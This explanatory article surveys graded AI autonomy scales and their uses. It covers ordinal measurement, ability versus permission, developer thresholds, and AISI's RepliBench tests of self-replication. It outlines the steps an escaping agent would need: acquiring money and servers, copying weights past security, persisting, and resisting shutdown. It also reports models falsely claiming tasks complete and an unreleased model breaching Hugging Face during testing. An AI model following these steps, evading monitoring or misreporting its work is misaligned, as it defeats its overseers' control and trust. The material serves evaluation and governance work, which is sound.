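# Graded scales for rating how far AI models can act autonomously

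## What a graded autonomy rating is, and what it can be a rating of

A graded autonomy rating places an AI system on an ordered set of levels according to how far it acts, or could act, without human direction or help. The levels range from systems that only respond when someone prompts them to systems that could operate for a long time, find their own resources and be under nobody's control. Developers and outside evaluators use these ratings to decide how much testing, monitoring and restriction a system needs.

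Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. When a user asks it to fix a fault in some software, it reads the files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if the fix fails. It is built on a *model*, a trained network that turns one piece of text into another. Anthropic has connected that model to tools and put it in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The whole assembly is an *agent*, though others use the word more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition is based on completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's is based on a model's control over its own process and tools.

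An evaluator who rates how far Claude Code can act on its own could be rating any of four things: what the agent is able to do, what people permit it to do, what anyone has seen it do, or how much harm would follow if it went wrong. The answers differ widely for Claude Code. Part of the evidence will probably come from a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment meant to keep a tested agent away from real systems. The evaluator may then compare the result with a *threshold*, a level at which a developer or regulator has said that some action must follow.

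### What the numbers mean

Autonomy levels are usually written as numbers, which can tempt readers to do arithmetic with them. But the levels form an *ordinal scale*, one whose levels have an order but no known distances between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as a classic example. Diamond ranks above quartz and quartz above talc, but the ranks don't show how much harder one is than another.

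According to Stevens, an ordinal scale is just as good after any renumbering that keeps its levels in order. A calculation on the ratings can therefore be tested by checking whether its conclusion still holds after such a renumbering. For example, an evaluator might rate two imaginary agents from 0 to 5 on three skills, then renumber the six levels as 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12. The new numbers are as legitimate as the old ones because the order is unchanged and the distances between levels were never known.

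| | Levels on three skills | Average | Average after renumbering | Median level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent B | 3, 3, 4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3 | 4 |

Agent B has the higher average on the old numbers and Agent A on the new ones, although neither agent has changed. The ranking by average therefore depends on how the levels are numbered, and so do ratios. Level 4 looks like twice level 2, but the renumbering turns the pair into 6 and 2, which looks like three times. The median and the highest score are safe, because the same case stays in the middle, or on top, whatever the labels. They rank the two agents differently here because the median measures typical skill and the highest score measures best skill. Choosing between them means deciding which skill matters more, and the numbering doesn't affect that choice. *Statistics and Theory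 of Measurement* (1996) states Stevens's rule in its general form, which allows only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of labels replaces another.

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and added that the error depends on how unequal the intervals are. Other statisticians thought his scheme too rigid. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people were designing statistical software around it while ignoring the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Their complaint is fair against treating scale types as strict rules, but it does little to justify averaging autonomy levels, because the intervals between those levels are probably very unequal. For example, a model's step from answering a question to calling a calculator is very different in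 size from its step from running a long project to paying for its own servers.

People average such scores anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a company's agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk and takes the mean. To keep the mean from hiding a serious risk, it puts any agent with at least one 3 in the top tier. A low rating requires every score to be 1, and a single 2 is enough for medium. Leaving aside a separate adjustment for autonomy level, the highest score alone therefore determines the tier, although the paper presents the average as separating low risk from medium. Using the highest score is arguably right for a safety scale.

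### Ability, permission, behaviour and harm

Level 3 can mean very different things on different autonomy scales, depending on what each scale describes. Lassiter and Bent sort the published scales on this basis. A scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describes task performance, and a level 3 system does most tasks independently. One by Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role, which at level 3 is a collaborator on equal terms with a human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describes the user's role, which at level 3 is a consultant to the agent.

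Laboratory tests address ability more directly than the other parts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human nearly five hours. This length is the model's *time horizon*, and newer models have exceeded it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that staff at the oil company ExxonMobil wrote for their own use, offers a coarser measure. Its ability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation independently. It gives advanced coding agents as its example of C4, which means planning and completing open-ended work from a goal. Claude Code would seem to belong at that level.

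Permission is a separate matter, as Feng and colleagues show with an example in which only the user's role changes. They use a single agent with the same model, tools and computer throughout, and the user always asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What happens after the request |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. |
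| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for preferences as it goes. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent comes back only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when an action needs the user's consent. |
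| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and has an emergency off-switch, and nothing else. |

All five versions are equally able, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, defining it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, which puts the user close to the collaborator role, but users can switch approvals off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched them off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The same product therefore has different permission levels for different users, and one user's level may change from week to week.

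A rating meant to describe permission can easily end up describing ability, as happens when Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure their levels. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help and rate it level 5 if it reached a set score on every task. If it failed, the evaluator would add a little more user involvement each round until it passed. This procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which is useful to know but is a measure of ability. An agent whose developer built it to ask before every step could still pass alone if the evaluator switched the asking off.

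Zheng and colleagues keep ability and permission separate by giving every system two scores. The C scale rates ability. The A scale rates permission, from A1, where a human calls the agent for one task at a time, to A5, where the organisation delegates authority and nobody supervises individual decisions. They describe two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate its ability at C4 because it can break a goal into parts and carry them out, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so it runs at A3, with a human watching and approving anything consequential. The other reads oilfield reports and advises engineers. It rates C3 and runs at A2, so it may recommend but not act, because nobody can undo a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well. They rate the parts of the drilling-data system at only C3 each. The planning appears when a supervising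 agent combines them, which is a good reason to rate whole agents rather than the models or components inside them. By the same scheme, Claude Code would be a C4 that runs at A3 by default and moves towards A4 as users stop approving individual steps.

In this framework, ability sets the upper limit on permission, which makes sense for a company deciding what to delegate. It is less helpful to someone worried about an agent that acts outside its instructions, because an A2 label does not by itself stop the agent from doing anything. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's permissions from its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for action within its reach. An agent may have orders never to send email and still have a working email account. Its permission level is then low, but the only thing preventing it from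 sending email is that it follows the order.

An agent's observed behavior is a third kind of fact. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile rose only from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Comparing these figures with the five-hour time horizon is a bit misleading, because the five hours measure how long a human would need, not how long the model runs, and METR's tests had no users to interrupt it. Anthropic makes this point too, but still concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which seems right. The rise in the longest run times was smooth across model releases, whereas better ability alone should have produced jumps, so much of it probably came from users assigning bigger jobs and trusting the tool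 more.

A modest record of behaviour is therefore weak evidence of modest ability, because most users want only a small change to a program, which takes 45 seconds. The record also depends on the conditions, since taking an action in a sandbox is very different from taking it on real systems with nobody watching. A grade for evidence is also easy to misread as a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on properties that might lead to humans losing control of AI. They rated the evidence that models can replicate autonomously as "speculative", because the two studies they had pointed in opposite directions. They state that their grades describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely anything is. The grades cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

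Harm does not reliably rise or fall with autonomy. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions by agents on its public interface, once for risk and once for autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Agents that sent out meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that moved metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are averages of ordinal scores, so they can be used to pick out extremes, but a score of 7.6 does not mean more than twice the autonomy of 2.9. Anthropic also could not tell which of the actions were simulated. Stix and colleagues leave autonomy out of their harm scale. They place scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). Their three degrees run from "deviation", which is fairly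 easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction.

Claude Code has no single harm rating, because the same model with the same permissions could be editing a hobby project or a hospital's live website. An evaluator can rate the harm only after learning where the agent will work. In early 2026, Claude Code was near the top of one scale for ability and in the middle of the matching scale for permission. It usually worked for less than a minute at a time, and its potential for harm depended on where it was used. "Level 4" would be an accurate description of it but a poor guide to most of what an evaluator wants to know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)*, which proposes six levels of autonomy for AI in research, similarly recommends reporting capability, reliability and risk separately alongside the level.

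### From dividing up work to testing for danger

The oldest scales dealt with how to divide a job between a human operator and a computer, and had little to do with danger. Liu and colleagues trace graded levels of automation back to a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors.

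Car makers and regulators know graded autonomy ratings from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, which writers on AI autonomy often borrow from. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level records only the intended roles of car and driver, not tested ability, permission or behaviour. The manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the feature to do, not on measurements. A driver who stops watching the road while using a level 1 feature still has the role of driver. A car that could drive itself anywhere but must stay inside the United States for legal reasons can still be level 5. SAE International denies that its levels are ordinal. It treats them as names for different divisions of labour, forbids fractions such as 2.5, and says that level 4 is not "better" than level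 3.

In 2023, researchers at METR, then called ARC Evals, were working on a threshold they called *autonomous replication and adaptation*. They were worried about an AI system that could make money, use it to buy computing power, install and run more copies of itself, and overcome obstacles along the way. In their rough definition, someone sets the system up in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money and a copy of its own model and software. The system meets the threshold if it can then pay for and create working copies of itself and become plausibly resilient to people's efforts to shut it down. The researchers relaxed the threshold in several ways to make it testable. For example, they required a system to go from one copy to only a few, and assumed that a system able to do that could go on to make many.

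Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale or SAE International's, this kind of scale leaves out permission, because the concern is a system running without anyone's consent. A high level on it is a warning, whereas on the earlier scales it was a design option. Some current scales mix the two kinds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has five levels of autonomy. Its level 3 is an agent with "delegated authority over external actions", which is a matter of permission. Its level 4 is an agent that "can acquire resources, spawn sub-agents, or modify its own deployment", where "can" might mean that the agent has the skill or that its owner has given it a budget and permission to act. A company's purchasing agent might qualify in the second sense but be unable to keep running for a week without the company. Claude Code's record in ordinary use, with a person at the keyboard and Anthropic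 running the servers, is little evidence of whether it could run without them.

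## Writing the levels, from background capability to durable independence

Anyone writing a scale for agents that run without consent has to start from a path to harm, a plausible account of how such an agent would cause serious damage. The path determines which skills belong on the scale. The writer then lists the steps the path requires, turns them into levels, sets a testable condition for crossing each boundary between levels, and decides what people must do once an agent meets that condition.

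### From a path to harm to a testable boundary

OpenAI is strict about which paths it accepts. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous abilities, a risk gets full treatment only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The bar is far lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company meets Californian and European rules. More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident is enough under that framework, so an agent could clearly matter there but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

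For an agent outside human control, METR's 2023 threshold of autonomous replication and adaptation provides a usable list of steps, from setting up a first copy to resisting shutdown. METR's 2024 example protocol for testing autonomy allowed for someone who steals a model and gives it harmful instructions, and for an agent that hires or manipulates people to do what it can't. So the list should cover what has to happen, without assuming that the agent has bad goals or does every part alone.

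Each step calls for a *component ability*, one skill that lasting autonomous operation would need, such as obtaining computing power. A boundary condition must then define these abilities in a way a tester can check. "The agent rents a server with a test account and gets a program running on it, without help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts" specifies the task, the help allowed and the pass mark, whereas "The agent is highly autonomous" specifies none of them. The condition should also specify the *elicitation*, the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since someone misusing the model would look for the same advantages.

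The last step is to attach a consequence to each level, because a level without one is only a description. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises developers to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific precautions at each one, and be ready to pause if the precautions aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that many developers' policies share. Deciding the response beforehand makes it harder for a developer with a finished, valuable model to talk itself out of acting.

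### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below follows this procedure for an agent that escapes human control. It is an illustration, not a published standard, and the consequences it lists are only examples.

| Level | Meaning | Condition for reaching it | Example consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Background skills only | None. The agent may write code or search the web, but has completed no step on the path. | Test each new version |
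| 1 | Single component abilities | The agent completes at least one step alone in a sandbox. | Test all the other steps |
| 2 | Several steps chained with human help | The agent completes two or more steps in sequence while a person fills gaps or corrects mistakes. | Limit its access to money and servers; monitor its use |
| 3 | The whole chain in a test environment | The agent completes every step in sequence, without help, in a sandbox. | Require safeguards that assume it could do the same on real systems |
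| 4 | Unauthorised action on real systems that ends once operators act | An investigation finds that the agent took such action. | Suspend the agent, investigate and tell those affected |
| 5 | Operation that survives attempts to end it | The agent is still running after a serious attempt to stop it. | Bring in other companies and the authorities |

Levels 0 to 3 describe ability, while levels 4 and 5 describe behaviour. This makes the ladder awkward to use, because a weaker agent can be rated above a more capable one. An agent that could survive for a year outside its operators' control but has never tried is at level 3. A much weaker agent that once found an open network connection and sent a message without permission is at level 4, even if it cannot pay for a server or copy itself.

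Ratings at the upper levels also depend on the operators. The same escape is level 4 if they shut the agent down within an hour and level 5 if they try and fail, so poor security can raise an agent's rating without any change in the agent. An escape that nobody notices, which might be the most worrying case, stays at level 4 by default because nobody has tried to end it.

A tester cannot deliberately show that an agent has reached level 4, because level 4 requires unauthorised action and anything the tester approves is authorised. An agent that completed the whole chain in an approved test on real systems would still be rated level 3, though on stronger evidence. Only an incident can put an agent at level 4 or 5, so precautions meant to prevent such an incident have to start at level 3 or earlier.

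A single ladder puts incidents and test results on the same scale, though two separate scales would be tidier. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by reporting two results, the highest ability shown and the highest behaviour on record. The weak agent would then be rated "ability 1, behaviour 4", and the strong one "ability 3, no unauthorised action on record".

### How many levels, and whether each includes those below

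In April 2025, OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two, keeping "High" and "Critical" and dropping "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development too for a model at Critical. This suggests that a scale meant to trigger action should include a level only if people would do something different on reaching it.

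Finer levels are useful for seeing a threshold coming, though. METR wanted its 2024 protocol to produce an evenly spaced measure, so that developers could tell how close they were to needing new precautions and forecast when they would get there. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6, which runs from 64 to 256 hours. An evaluator averages the agent's success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. The agent's horizon in hours is then

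H = 4^L / 60

An agent that passed everything on levels 0 to 2 and nothing above would have L = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, just over METR's rounded upper limit for level 2. Adding levels is more defensible here than on an autonomy ladder, because the human working time at each level is a known multiple of that at the level below. The result isn't quite the time horizon METR reports today.

Two of METR's made-up examples show what happens when an agent doesn't master the levels in order.

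| Level | Human time | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

If an evaluator required 80% success at each level before counting the next, the steady agent would reach level 2 and the uneven agent would stay at level 0, the reverse of METR's ranking. This strict rule is probably better for assigning office work, since few people would want an assistant that fails three small jobs in ten. It is worse for assessing danger, because an agent that succeeds at one month-long project in five is alarming no matter how often it fails at short ones, especially if someone can run it many times.

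On the illustrative ladder, a reader can infer the lower abilities from a rating of 3, because an agent can't complete the whole chain without completing each step. A rating of 4 doesn't imply the abilities at level 3, as the agent with the open network connection shows. Level 5 would normally require most of the abilities in the chain, but a human accomplice could supply some of them, so a reader can't safely infer the lower abilities from a 5.

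*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a meeting of experts at Oxford University's AI governance initiative, says that the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them depend on what is causing the risk and how much of it society will tolerate. Its example has four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". It adds that companies currently set these levels themselves because regulators haven't stepped in.

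### Setting a safety margin

Tests tend to underestimate a model, since a better prompt or tool might later get more out of it. A threshold therefore needs a margin if safeguards are to be ready in time. METR's 2024 protocol is an early and unusually explicit example. If the 95% confidence interval around a model's score included the threshold, the developer had to run more tests or treat the model as over it. The developer would also adjust the score for whatever further training or better elicitation might add before comparing it with the threshold.

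METR felt able to defend only one conversion from scores to precautions. It judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer released it or scaled it up by a factor of four. METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a different calculation, but it leaves little doubt that leading models have exceeded the one-hour limit. Developers can therefore no longer use this threshold to show that those models are safe, although by METR's reasoning exceeding it doesn't make them dangerous.

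METR justified such caution by arguing that stopping to gather more information is fairly inexpensive. A developer whose model crossed the line would often need to pause and build better tests rather than pay for expensive protection against a risk that might not exist. METR also recognized that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted, so outsiders would have to examine them.

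OpenAI now builds a safety margin into the burden of proof, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* has a similar rule for access, under which a system that hasn't yet demonstrated its safety may be placed provisionally in the next tier up. This caution is reasonable when deciding on precautions, but it can confuse anyone who reads the rating later, because "High" may mean that a model showed the ability or only that nobody could rule it out. The developer should publish which of the two a rating reflects.

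An ordinal scale has no half levels, so a safety margin has to be defined by another condition. For example, a company could apply the level 3 precautions to any agent that completes all but one step of the chain, or that needs only one hint from a person.

### The thresholds developers have adopted

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The early policies featured autonomous replication prominently, but developers have now moved their firmest thresholds towards AI that speeds up AI research.

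AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first framework to December 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI split the framework's Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research" categories, which have neither. OpenAI said the paths to harm for these two were not mature enough, whereas self-improvement could bring a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. Replication is therefore less prominent in OpenAI's main policy than it was in 2023, although its definition (surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources) is close to the top of the illustrative ladder.

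It reappears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory and keeps separate from the risks of self-improvement. An agent at tier 3 outperforms top experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it will evade human control. One of OpenAI's examples is acquiring resources "against active countermeasures". The tiers combine working skill with skill at deception, so they are hard to apply to a model that is very good at one and poor at the other. But all three describe ability, so OpenAI avoids the illustrative ladder's switch to describing behaviour.

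Anthropic's policy originally set out capability levels and the precautions each would require. In 2024 the company downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that called for further testing, and made automated AI research a threshold. It rebuilt the policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, is organised around a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

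GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that the value of this change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Both points seem right. Flexibility makes a policy easier to keep, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the company will do.

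Google DeepMind followed a similar course. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. By September 2025, the company had replaced this level with levels for "instrumental reasoning", which depend on whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. At the first level, basic oversight is no longer enough, and at the second, even automated monitoring of the model's reasoning may fail. DeepMind has separate levels for AI that accelerates or automates AI research.

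| Developer and threshold | Wording, in short | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
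| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Carries out a long series of actions, undirected, that is enough to cause a High-level harm | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
| OpenAI, autonomous replication | Survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources, causing severe harm | Possible promotion to a tracked category |
| OpenAI, loss of control, tiers 1 to 3 | From reliable multi-step work to long autonomous operation that monitoring can't keep track of | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
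| Anthropic, AI-accelerated progress | AI help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Handled under a policy of risk reports, outside review and safety goals |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning (2025) | Human control can't be assured with basic oversight or, at the higher level, with automated monitoring | Automated monitoring at the first level; further measures still under research for the second |

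Under OpenAI's policy, a halt lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs, so OpenAI both triggers the halt and sets the condition for lifting it. It had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing and early results suggested that another, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions both developments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and set out stronger safeguards for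 release.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a problem with making precautions depend on ratings. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring is now compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as the company's Sol model, and it requires about 20% more computing. This threshold is defined by comparison with a known model. It is easy to apply early, but it doesn't refer to any particular harm.

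OpenAI has gone further in tying precautions to stages of a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers three stages, which 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model to behave well. Employees may then use the model outside isolation, with access to the internet and the company's code, but only after tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Public release brings more testing, including by outside parties for the most capable models. Each move to a new stage follows a safety review of the model and its safeguards, and weak evidence can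 lead OpenAI to stop training or withhold release.

Stages, unlike levels, can cover a model in training, which is already acting inside its developer's computers before anyone has rated it. Caputo and colleagues similarly recommend assigning tiers repeatedly, starting before training with an estimate of what the model will be able to do. But a stage doesn't measure ability, so reviewers still need something like levels to decide how strong the safeguards at each stage should be.

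MAIAM, by contrast, uses autonomy to help decide who may use a system. Its scale runs from an agent that only responds to prompts (0), through one that uses tools within a single turn with human confirmation (1), one that carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints (2) and one with delegated authority (3), to one that acquires resources (4). Either of the top two levels pushes a system towards the most restricted of three access tiers, even if its other abilities would put it in a lower one. MAIAM also scores capability, field of use, and purpose and safety, and the highest result determines the tier. It calls for independent bodies to define the tiers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply their own thresholds. On the illustrative ladder, an agent with checkpoints and one with delegated authority could both be at level 3, because removing a checkpoint changes what an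 agent is permitted to do, not what it is able to do.

MAIAM also includes a capability ceiling above which nobody should build a system. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, likewise argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both are stricter than the usual threshold, which allows a developer to continue once it has the right safeguards.

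### Observed and expected triggers

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

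Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, which depends on many models, their users and available computing power, so testing one model cannot show whether the company has met the threshold. Outsiders may also interpret the same record differently, and METR has disputed Anthropic's August account of the acceleration.

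OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how late a rating could come if it waited for observed results. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeping up that pace for several months. Three months at that rate would produce about three generations, so the model that started the acceleration would be long out of date by the time the lagging indicator was met. OpenAI partly addresses this by asking for extra safeguards during the development of models it forecasts will reach Critical.

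Triggers based on expectation are therefore better for precautions, but they are harder for outsiders to check because a company's forecast rests on internal plans and judgement rather than a repeatable test. A company could also avoid a burdensome threshold by continually forecasting that it is still a year away. Anthropic's announcement ran against that incentive, which makes it more credible. An evaluator should still record an expected crossing separately from a rating. If a company expects its next model to complete the whole chain, it has good reason to prepare level 3 safeguards now, but its present model remains at level 2.

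### Why the thresholds contain so few numbers

Most of these thresholds rely on words such as "reliably" and "broadly equivalent". Critics would like numbers, as in other dangerous industries. Caputo and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation safety experts estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then decide which combinations are acceptable. In one of their examples, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% makes them unacceptable. A threshold based on ability shows only that a hazard exists, so the public has to guess how much risk it is accepting. The concern matters more now that laws refer to these policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of the policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management to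 find out what they commit companies to.

Developers have several reasons for defining levels in words rather than scores. OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests but treats them only as indications, because a test may be flawed and is only a proxy for the ability it measures. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, can ask for deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI also doubts that safety arguments for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

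Caputo and colleagues accept part of this. They find it particularly hard to estimate how severe losing control of an AI would be, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where numbers would have enormous margins of error, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the complete harmful scenario at the top and partial versions below. The illustrative ladder is roughly such a scale. METR's experience in 2024 also supports this approach, because METR could calculate a horizon to the nearest tenth of an hour but could defend only one very cautious link between that figure and the risk of catastrophe.

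These are good reasons not to give a probability of disaster for each level, but weaker reasons for leaving numbers out of the levels' conditions. A developer that can't say how likely an agent is to escape can still specify how many attempts the agent gets at each task, how much help is allowed and what success rate counts as "reliably". OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling show that developers can put figures in a threshold, though these measure the pace of research and not the harm that might follow.

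## Testing the abilities that the levels refer to

A developer who has chosen a success rate and a number of attempts still needs a task for the agent. The server-rental condition in the previous section requires 10 successes in 20 attempts. To test it, someone has to build an imitation of a cloud provider's website, write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide when a run ends.

The tester also needs a rule for scoring each run, and asking the agent whether it finished is a poor one. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models could copy themselves, some models reported a task as complete without having done anything (*RepliBench*, 2025). A tester can more reliably check that an agent has set up a new server by running a short program that sends the server a request and waits for the right reply. But automatic checks push testers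 towards tasks with a clear right answer, because it is much harder to check whether, for example, an agent's plan for earning money is any good.

One run isn't enough to test an ability, because a model may act differently when given the same instructions twice. Twenty attempts will usually separate a weak agent from a strong one. If the pass mark is 10 successes, an agent with a true success rate of 30% has about a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 70% has a 98% chance. The test is much less reliable for agents near the pass mark. An agent with a true rate of 45% would pass about four times in ten, and one with a true rate of 55% would fail a quarter of the time.

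### RepliBench: replication in parts

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench for AISI to test how close models were to spreading copies of themselves across the internet. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. They started with successful replication, asked what an agent would need for it, and kept dividing the answers until they had parts they could test. This gave them four component abilities and 20 families of tasks. They count 86 individual tasks, although AISI's summary also gives the number as 65.

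| Component ability | Example task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; failed identity checks |
| Obtaining model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security; struggled with more realistic defences |
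| Replicating onto computing power | Start a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Could start rented servers; struggled to set up a robust agent from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for running a network of machines to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep lasting access |

Every task ran in a sandbox. AISI simulated outside services where it could, including cloud providers, payment companies, and the emails and text messages that confirm a new account. Agents also tried to persuade simulated people to give them money, with some success. These simulations protect the public, but they make some results hard to apply outside the sandbox. An agent that opens an account on an imitation website has shown that it can follow the steps, but a real provider may also have staff looking for fraud, which the imitation lacks unless the tester simulated them too.

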